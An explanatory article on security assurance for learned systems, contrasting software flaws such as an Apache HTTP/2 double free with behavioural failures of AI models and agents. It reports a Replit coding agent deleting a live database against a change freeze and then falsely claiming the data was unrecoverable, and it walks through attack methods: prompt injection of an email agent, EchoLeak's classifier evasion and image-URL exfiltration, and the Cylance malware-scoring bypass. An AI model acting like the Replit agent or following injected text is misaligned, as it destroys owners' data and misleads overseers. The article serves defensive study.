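# Security assurance for learned decision-making systems

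## The basics of computer security and of learned systems

Security assurance for learned systems means establishing good grounds for believing that a system trained on data will stay within the limits its owners set, even when someone is trying to push it past them. It draws on computer security and machine learning, which developed separately. Computer security took shape around protecting computers, networks, accounts and hand-written software against unauthorised access and use, work known as infrastructure security. Machine learning produces learned systems, whose decisions come from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring models and the language models behind chat assistants.

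A learned system can make a harmful or forbidden decision even when it runs exactly as built and no attacker has broken into or replaced any part of it. This is a behavioural failure, and the methods engineers developed for faulty code are poorly suited to it. Following those methods through a case they handle well helps show why.

### One flaw in a web server

Security work starts from an asset, which is anything worth protecting. One example is a company's web server, including the program that answers requests from browsers, the machine it runs on and the customer records it uses. The company needs a security policy that states which actions and flows of information are allowed. The policy might let anyone fetch the public pages, for instance, but let only administrators run commands on the machine. Practitioners sort the aims of such policies into confidentiality (keeping information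 secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running).

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets somebody break the security policy, and an exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as something that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so a system without a policy, even an implicit one, can't have a vulnerability.

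Version 2.4.66 of the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used free web server, had a vulnerability in its handling of HTTP/2, the protocol that lets a browser run many requests, called streams, over one connection. Bartlomiej Dmitruk, one of the two people who found the vulnerability, explained the mechanism to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker opens a stream and cancels it before the server has finished registering it. Two routines react to the cancellation, and each adds the stream to a list of memory to release. The server therefore releases the same memory twice, an error called a double free, and the process crashes. The attack requires no password, only one connection and two short messages. Apache restarts the process but loses every request it was serving, and the attacker can repeat the attack.

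An attacker can go further by placing forged data at the released address, so that the second release runs a command of the attacker's choice. Dmitruk and the other finder, Stanislaw Strzalkowski, got this to work in a laboratory within minutes, although it depends partly on chance and on learning certain memory addresses beforehand. The crash harms only availability, while running commands also puts the customer records at risk.

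Organisations look for weaknesses like this through penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing* describes the practice as a way to gain assurance by trying to breach a system with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. A tester who found version 2.4.66 could send the two messages, see the process crash and record the steps so that the owner can repeat them.

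A publicly disclosed flaw also needs a name that everyone can use. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-23918 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international catalogue. The CVE Program recommends separate identifiers for flaws that developers can fix independently. Records should identify the faulty component, down to the function if necessary, and the version that contains the fix.

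The flaw then receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Apache flaw scores 8.8. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "high" and those from 9.0 as "critical", and it cautions that CVSS does not measure risk. The score comes from a formula whose inputs are judgements. OSV's *CVE-2026-23918* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists them: an attack over the network, low complexity, no action needed from a user, high impact on all three aims, and an attacker who already holds low-level privileges. The last input is hard to reconcile with Dmitruk's account of the crash, or with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server* (2026), which describes an attacker who has not logged in. Changing that input to "none"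 raises the score to 9.8, which is critical.

The developers corrected the source code on 11 December 2025, the day after the flaw was reported, but did not release the repaired version, 2.4.67, until 4 May 2026, according to the flaw's official record, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache HTTP Server* (2026). Covener's *CVE-2026-23918* (2026), an announcement posted to a public mailing list the same day, recommended upgrading. Debian, a Linux distribution, has a tracker page, also titled *CVE-2026-23918*, that links to a specific change in the code and lists a repaired package still based on 2.4.66. The maintainers could apply the correction to the old version without changing the rest of the program.

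A patch works only once administrators install it, and they may have thousands of machines to update. Meanwhile, an operations team watches the logs, which are records that programs keep of their activity. Woods and Li (2026), in *Security Engineering*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, describe this monitoring as a safety net behind the preventive measures. The team looks for malware, data leaving the network or odd requests for access, and tries to contain any intrusion it could not prevent. For the Apache flaw, repeated crashes of server processes would be a telling sign. WASOC's *Apache HTTP Server Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, recorded no reports of exploitation on that government's networks and advised administrators to apply the vendor's fix.

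### The parts that have to work

This cycle deals with flaws one at a time, after someone has found them. Another tradition in security is to start from the design and identify the parts of a system that must be free of flaws. Those parts form the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the base to include any hardware, firmware or software that helps enforce the policy.

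Whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the policy. Suppose the operating system confines the web server to its own files. An attacker who takes over the web server still cannot open the payroll records. For the rule "web visitors never see the payroll", the trusted computing base therefore includes the operating system but not the web server. It does include the web server for the rule "the website stays up". Engineers try to keep the base small because they have to examine all of it.

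Security engineers want the core of a system to be a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request against the policy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The policy is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or device. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that item, such as read it or write to it.

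Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism, and later practice has made them four:

- It is tamper-proof: no attacker can alter it.
- It is always invoked: the check happens on every request.
- It is non-bypassable: no other route leads to the protected object. A document store that checks every request fails here if anyone can read its backup disk directly.
- It is evaluable: it is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

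These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

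### Security and the grounds for believing in it

Security is a property of a system. Assurance is justified confidence that the system has that property, together with the work of producing that confidence. Woods and Li describe the distinction as "whether a system is secure, and how you're sure of this". A server may be free of flaws even though nobody can show it, and there may be impressive evidence for the security of a server that is full of flaws.

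Anderson saw that a failed attack proves little about a system's security. Testers in "tiger teams" had exposed weaknesses both in standard commercial systems and in systems supposedly modified to make them secure, but the results depended heavily on who was on the team. Repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that others did not remain. If a team had found none, which had not yet happened, the system's security would have remained unknown. This is why the monitor must be small enough to analyse, so that confidence rests on an examination of the whole mechanism rather than on what one team happens to find.

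The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, make assurance a formal procedure. The current edition of their opening part is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The vendor writes a security target, which states the product's security functions and the conditions under which the vendor claims the product provides them. Buyers or a user community can write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of product such as firewalls or smart cards, and a vendor can then claim that its target conforms to the profile. An independent laboratory compares the product with its target. The evaluation provides what ISO/IEC calls "a level of confidence" that the product meets the requirements.

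Many evaluations report the level of assurance as a grade from EAL1 to EAL7, where EAL stands for evaluation assurance level. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the finished product against its specification and reads the user guidance. EAL4, the usual grade for commercial operating systems, is about the highest a vendor can economically reach with an existing product. EAL7 requires extensive formal analysis and suits only products with a narrow function, such as a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

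The grade reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Several versions of Microsoft Windows hold EAL4 certificates with additions, yet Microsoft kept issuing security patches for them. One evaluation assumed that all connected systems were under the same management and policy, which is not how most people use Windows. In 2017 researchers found that certified smart-card products generated weak cryptographic keys, but the French and German certification bodies did not revoke the certificates. A buyer learns rather little from the grade alone. The security target matters more, but even writing one is difficult for a learned system.

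### How a learned system works

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand might include the rule "block any message from an unknown sender that has a program attached". The rule is on a particular line of code, where a colleague can read, dispute or delete it.

A learned filter has no such line. In its simplest form it turns each message into numbers x₁ to xₙ, perhaps counts of particular words, and computes a score

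s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and blocks the message if s exceeds a threshold. The weights w are the parameters. Training sets them. A program runs the filter on messages that people have already labelled as spam or genuine, measures the total error with a function L, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. After many repetitions the weights fit the examples well. Nobody chose their values, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would call a rule.

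The formula gives an answer for any input, including inputs unlike everything in the training data. If all the examples were in English, the filter will still score a Finnish invoice, and users can't tell from the score that it means little. Engineers call a difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use a distribution shift. It can arise by accident, as new customers arrive or habits change, and an attacker can also search for inputs unlike the training data.

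Language models follow the same principle with billions of parameters, arranged in many layers. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a score zᵢ for every token that could come next, which the program converts into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. The program usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the same question can produce different answers. Always taking the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences between runs can still change which token is chosen when the scores are close. Developers train the model further to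 follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training also only adjusts the parameters, so it makes refusals more likely but doesn't add a rule that forces the model to refuse.

A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program connects it to tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The program gives the model a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, written in a set format, the program carries out the request, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document the agent opens as one sequence of tokens.

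Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream, and training does not guarantee that the model will always keep them apart.

### A company email agent

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its customer mailbox. The agent reads incoming mail, searches internal documents and sends replies. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the agent finds the date in the delivery schedule and writes back.

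Then a stranger writes with a question about prices and, lower in the message, instructs the assistant to look up the company's contract with a certain supplier and include the terms in its answer. If the model complies, the document store returns the contract because the agent's account has permission to read it, and the mail server delivers the reply because the account has permission to send mail. Both checks apply their rules correctly, and the contract terms leave the company without anyone stealing a password or corrupting memory.

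An agent can disclose confidential information even when no one is attacking it. If a customer asks whether a better price is possible, the agent might find an internal memo on the largest discount the sales staff may offer and quote it. The reply would be accurate and helpful, but the company would not want it sent.

### Four assumptions of the older practice

The Apache flaw was serious, but it was convenient to handle because defenders could rely on four assumptions that may not hold for the email agent.

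One difference is that Dmitruk could trace the Apache flaw to the clean-up code in a single source file, h2_mplx.c, whereas the email agent's tendency to obey a stranger's email is spread over parameters that also produce its useful replies. The CVE Program does not let its members decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses artificial intelligence, but anyone writing a record for the email agent would have trouble naming the faulty part as precisely as Apache could.

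Security engineers also assume that somebody can write the policy down. Anderson's table works because "this program may read that file" is either true or false. Whether the agent may mention a delivery date, a discount or a contract depends on who is asking and why, and a table of accounts and files has no place to record that. The company could forbid the agent to open contracts at all, but then the agent would give useless answers to customers who ask about their own contracts.

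A further assumption is that a test can be repeated. The two messages that crash Apache work on any default installation with the affected settings, so a tester can send them before the patch and again after it. Some exploits are less repeatable, such as the command-running attack on the same server, which depends partly on chance. Chance is part of the email agent's normal operation, so a malicious message that it ignores on Monday may succeed on Tuesday with no change to the system. One harmless reply is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

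The last assumption is that a patch removes the flaw. This is not always true even for written software. Woods and Li cite a count from 2022 in which 17 of the 41 flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed were variants of flaws reported earlier. Still, a developer who finds the root cause of a double free can remove it without changing the surrounding code. Retraining the email agent on examples of malicious mail only makes it less likely to obey such mail, and also changes the parameters it uses to handle honest customers' messages.

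## The argument that assuring learned systems will succeed infrastructure security

If the email agent resists the methods that worked on the Apache flaw, security specialists may need to spend their time differently. One argument goes further and concludes that assuring learned systems will succeed infrastructure security as the main work of the profession. It has three premises:

1. Written software contains a finite number of flaws, and AI now finds and fixes them cheaply.
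2. People are handing more consequential decisions to learned systems.
3. The failures of those systems do not yield to the methods that work on written software.

Therefore the scarce human work in security moves to assuring learned systems.

The conclusion has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, assurance replaces infrastructure security because AI secures networks and written software with little expert help, and the experts move to other work. On the weak reading, infrastructure still needs many experts, but they use their judgement less to find flaws and more to decide what a system may do and whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Both readings concern where skilled judgement is scarce, which doesn't determine how many people the profession will employ.

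### How AI changed the search for flaws

Until recently, a shortage of skilled attackers protected a lot of software. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting flaws, recalls experts learning the details of font-rendering code to help them break into browsers, which are valuable targets. Few gave routers or printers the same attention. Ptacek expects AI agents to take over most of this research and to target all kinds of software.

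Ptacek describes a very simple method used by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to find vulnerabilities in a program. A short script goes through the source files one at a time. For each file, the script tells Claude that it is competing in a hacking contest and asks it to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting with that file. A second run checks whether each reported flaw is exploitable. Because the model's output is partly random and each run starts in a different place, the runs explore different paths through the code. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100 per cent. Carlini's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity flaws.

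Exploits suit this kind of search because they either work or fail. Logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should behave, are harder to find. If an online shop applies a discount twice, for example, nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

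In 2026 the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit organisation behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, estimated that projects with the means and motivation could drastically reduce their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. It guessed that the reduction could be as much as 95 per cent. It reasoned that a program has a finite number of flaws and each fix removes one, although new code, including the fixes, can add more.

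That last qualification matters a good deal. Suppose each release adds a new flaws, and between releases the developers remove a fraction r of the N flaws already there. Then

N(next) = (1 − r)N + a

and the number settles at a/r. With ten new flaws per release and a tenth of the existing ones removed each time, it settles at 100. If AI raises the share removed to a half, it settles at 20. Attackers have far fewer flaws to find, but in both cases the developers end up fixing ten flaws per release, as many as they add. Better searching lowers the exposure, while the long-run repair work falls only if developers write fewer flaws in the first place. ISRG accordingly recommends using language models to review new code before it goes in, and moving to safer programming languages such as Rust, which rule out whole classes of memory error.

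### What happened to Firefox

ISRG's main example is the browser Firefox. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks early in 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

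Flaws kept turning up in Firefox. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 of them, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). None were rated critical, but 108 were rated high, the next category down. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security model had found 81 undisclosed flaws in the browser and that OpenAI had sent Mozilla suggested fixes.

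These counts can neither confirm nor refute the 95 per cent figure, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had in January. Changes in record-keeping also inflate the counts. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under one CVE identifier and now publishes an advisory for each. Vendors don't have to assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves, so a low count may mean only that a vendor didn't disclose what it found.

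The overlap between independent searches would be better evidence of how many flaws remain. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 80 of them are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. The searches have found 120 different flaws, so about five remain. If only ten are the same, the estimated total is 1,000 and about 810 would remain. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are easier for every model to find, which is likely when developers train models on similar material. A count of new finds alone, such as OpenAI's 81, isn't enough to make this estimate.

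The Firefox example therefore supports the claim that AI finds flaws quickly and that a well-staffed project can keep fixing them, but it is much weaker evidence that the work is nearly finished.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs, which can rule out a whole kind of flaw, including flaws nobody has found. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the start-up Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

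They began with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It can try only a tiny share of the possibilities, since there are already about 4.3 billion different inputs of just four bytes. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a limit:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally.

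A program exits normally if it doesn't crash, make a memory-safety error or fail an internal check, so a double free like Apache's would make the statement false. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 tests. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the proof checker Rocq can check them, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Claude. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

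The guarantee covers only the code that the 239 tests reach, so other routes into the same libraries may still contain flaws. It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 used in most servers, and running on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. It also doesn't establish that the output is right, so a library that misread every date but never crashed would satisfy it. In one case Claude proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published specification.

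Other groups are extending some of these limits. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Their agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. Those 26,000 lines are in effect the proof's trusted computing base. If one of them misstates what Signal should guarantee, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong property.

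Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Keles points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs for the same reason. This is good evidence for the weak reading from ordinary software, where machines do most of the proving but people still have to decide what is worth proving.

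### Decisions already in the hands of learned systems

Security work has examples of the second premise. In Carlini's procedure, the model judges which of its own reports describe real flaws. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of a software kit for building agents, and that a couple of short prompts yielded 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes models that find critical flaws in major browsers and in operating systems such as FreeBSD, and also write the patches.

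Criminals also delegate decisions to learned systems. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes an attacker who used Claude to automate an entire extortion operation, including deciding which data to steal and how much money to demand.

Most of the defensive examples include a check that the email agent lacks. Running an exploit shows whether it works, a proof checker rejects a bad proof, and a developer can review a proposed change before accepting it. The second premise matters most where no such check exists and a wrong decision takes effect immediately. Examples from software engineering are weak evidence of how common such unchecked decisions have become in medicine, lending or transport, where the consequences for other people may be greater.

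So far, the third premise rests on the contrast between the Apache flaw and the email agent. It would be false if retraining could remove a bad behaviour as reliably as a patch removes a double free, or if limits on an agent's access made its mistakes harmless. It would also be weaker if the process measures of software security apply to AI, as some engineers believe.

### Software that nobody can fix in time

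Firefox has paid developers and a quick way to deliver updates. Many projects lack the money for AI audits, the developer time to act on them or a fast way to deliver fixes to users. Others can audit their own code but not the libraries they depend on. ISRG expects projects that don't audit to become extremely vulnerable and trivial to attack. Some equipment in banks and hospitals can't update itself, and Ptacek notes that somebody has to drive to it and press a button.

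Supporters of the succession argument can answer that help is getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an opt-in service that looks for flaws in open-source software, and ISRG points projects to programmes that pay for audits. For devices beyond repair, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, recommends a restrictive and constantly updated firewall. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, similarly argues that "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a flaw without changing the faulty program, still comes down to layered defences and sound application security. These answers are reasonable, but all create infrastructure work. Someone has to know that the old device exists, decide what it may connect to and keep its firewall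 up to date.

Attackers also have the tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges, according to EconoTimes. A patch can also guide attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find what changed. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can turn Firefox patches into attacks on older versions. This makes a delay like the nearly five months between Apache's fix and its release much more dangerous.

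Layered defences already protect less well than they did, though a friend of Ptacek's at a large vendor expected them to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. A browser, for instance, runs web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions, so an attacker must exploit several flaws in sequence. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

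Defenders do have one lasting advantage because they can search their code for flaws before they release it. Schneier and Raghavan think the defence will probably win eventually, especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, but that a few years of constant hacks may come first. If they are right, the strong reading is premature at best. AI has made flaws easier to find and the remaining human tasks, such as getting a fix onto every machine, more urgent.

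### Weaknesses in the mathematics

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics beneath the software and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer, use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

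The US government had issued two notices three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies said in one notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

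No single patch can fix this kind of weakness. Each organisation has to find every place where it uses an affected algorithm, including in old devices, and switch to a replacement that the other end of each connection also supports. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Proofs about code offer little protection against weak algorithms, because a program can implement one correctly.

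One reply is that the job is large but finite, because the replacement standards exist and AI can help install them. That may be true of this migration, but the joint statement also notes that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and the replacements now face much stronger attempts. The first premise covers flaws in written software but not the assumptions the software relies on, which AI has just shown to be less settled than people thought.

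### Models need ordinary protection too

A learned system is also a piece of infrastructure. The company's email agent runs on servers and uses accounts, a document store and a mail system. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can read the contracts without tricking the model. A thief can copy the files that hold the model's parameters, and anyone who can alter the training data may be able to change how the model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models after the cryptographic findings. Assuring a learned system therefore depends on infrastructure security and can't simply replace it.

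One reply is that AI could also do much of this protective work. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* considers how an AI company might guard against its own staff. An AI could read every command employees type and block the suspicious ones. It could carry out administrative tasks itself, so that fewer people need dangerous permissions. It could write the detailed permission lists that people find too tedious to write, and investigate alerts that nobody has time for.

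The proposal assumes that the AI doing this work is not trying to undermine it, and treats jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions) as a crucial problem. A company that adopted the proposal would need fewer human guards, but the safety of its servers and files would depend on how well it had assured the model guarding them.

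## What counts as a behavioural failure

When something goes wrong with a model that guards a company's servers or answers its mail, investigators need to know what kind of fault to look for. A behavioural failure is a harmful or forbidden decision by a learned system that is running as built, when nobody has broken into or replaced any of its components. For example, the contract terms in the email agent's document store could leak in any of the following ways, but only the last is a behavioural failure.

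| Kind of failure | What went wrong | How the contract terms get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software bug | Written code departs from what its programmers intended | A fault in the document store attaches the wrong file to a reply |
| Breach | Somebody gains access without permission or replaces a component | A thief logs in with an administrator's password |
| Misuse | A person with legitimate access uses it for a forbidden purpose | An employee asks the agent for the terms and sells them |
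| Wrong specification | The owner asked for the wrong thing | The company's own instructions tell the agent to quote supplier contracts |
| Behavioural failure | The learned system decides badly while running as built | The agent obeys a stranger's email |

A system is "running as built" if its parameters are the ones the developer released and the surrounding program executes its code correctly, even if the system doesn't do what the developer wanted. "Forbidden" means prohibited by the security policy, including its unwritten parts.

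Because parts of a specification are unwritten, a wrong specification is the problem hardest to distinguish from a behavioural failure. The agent that quoted an internal memo on discounts to a customer is an example. The specification was wrong if the company had told the agent to answer price questions from any internal document, but the failure was behavioural if the company had told it to keep memos private. If the company had said nothing, the answer depends on what the company could reasonably expect the agent to do without being told, and people will disagree about that.

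The definition also applies to single decisions, and one incident can contain several failures of different kinds.

### A leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats and passing it to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data through it by sending a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

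The researchers wrote the email's instructions as if for its human reader and never mentioned an AI, which got the email past a classifier meant to catch prompt injections. The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. When an employee asked one of them, the model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive material from the rest of its context and wrote it into the web address of an image. Without anyone having to click on anything, the employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the address, including the sensitive material, towards the attacker's server.

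Two ordinary safeguards should have stopped the last step. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in another format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. An engineer can find and correct both weaknesses. The model's decision to act on a stranger's email was a behavioural failure. So was the classification of the email as harmless, because the classifier is also a learned system.

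The leak required both kinds of fault. With a working filter and a tighter list of sites, the secret would have appeared only in an answer to an employee who was entitled to see it. If the model had ignored the email, this attacker could not have used the two gaps. The customer-mail agent lacks that second line of defence because its job is to send replies to strangers.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the finders disclosed the flaw publicly in June, and that no evidence of real attacks emerged. The changes included stripping certain links and images from incoming external mail and, reportedly, an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These measures control what reaches the model but don't make it any better at telling a stranger's instructions from its owner's.

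### An antivirus that malware could talk round

Cylance PROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it reduced each program to 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on text in the file.

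The vendor had also added a short list of program families, which overrode the network's score. The researchers guessed that the vendor had later retrained the network to accept the harmless families, and that text from those programs now counted too strongly in a file's favour. When they appended text from one such program to a known hacking tool, the tool still ran and its score rose from −852 to +999.

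The spam filter's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a program's malicious features add 8 to its score and the filter blocks anything above 5. The attacker can't remove those features without breaking the program but can add text whose weights total −4, which brings the score down to 4. Cylance's network had several layers, so its arithmetic was more complicated, but adding benign features still outweighed the malicious ones.

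The trick worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, lists a reported success rate of about 85 per cent and 50 per cent in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50 per cent, an attacker needs only a couple of tries on average.

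On a victim's computer, the antivirus would have run exactly as built and classified malware as harmless. The text added to the malware contained no instructions for the network to follow, so behavioural failures include more than prompt injection.

One could still call this a software bug, because text appended to a program never runs and hand-written code could have ignored it. Cylance's repair was partly consistent with that view, since it added tamper checks to the code that reads files. But Cylance also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and adjusted the network to detect when some features carried too much weight. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution and thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", though it inferred this from other neural networks and not from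 a test of the repaired product. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the original trick still worked on the home edition, though Cylance may simply not have patched that edition yet.

### A database deleted without an attacker

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". SaaStr, the software-business community Lemkin founded, also published an account.

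The Replit agent's deletion of SaaStr's live data is the clearest behavioural failure of the cases here. No outsider took part, the agent used permissions it already held, and its instructions were plain. Replit's design made the damage possible by giving the agent direct access to live data while the app was still in development. The instruction to freeze changes existed only as text in the model's input, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it on the platform. A reference monitor with a rule against deleting live data would have blocked the command regardless of why the model issued it.

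The agent's own explanation, that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty, is poor evidence of the cause, though accounts of the incident often repeat it. A language model produces explanations of its conduct in the same way as any other text. This agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, a claim that was easier to check, and Lemkin then recovered the data. The false claim was a second behavioural failure, and according to SaaStr it nearly prevented the recovery.

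Replit fixed this by taking a permission away from the agent. *Development and production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, explains that the agent now experiments on a separate development database. It can read a copy of the live database but cannot change the live database itself. Changes to the development database's structure still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. This limit holds however badly the model behaves, which supports the view that restricting access can make some of a learned system's mistakes harmless. It does not prevent false statements, which an agent can make without any database permissions.

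### Model files that carry hostile code

The definition should also exclude some incidents that involve AI, such as attacks that hide malicious code in a model file. Developers often download trained models from public sites like Hugging Face. Some file formats store more than parameters, and loading a file in the common Pickle format can run any code its author put inside.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 such files. Their tool recorded each file's requests to the operating system and compared them with a list of the actions that loading a model should require. It flagged 23 files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some opened a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. The true number may be higher, because the team left out almost 11,000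 files that needed extra software and the tool has no special defence against code that hides its malicious behaviour when it is being monitored.

Pickle runs code on loading by design, so an attack that uses this feature involves no malfunction in the usual sense. It is still not a behavioural failure, because the harm comes from the attacker's code and not from a decision that the parameters produced. The file could contain an excellent model or no working model at all. Digregorio and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks on the host computer and attacks on a model's predictions.

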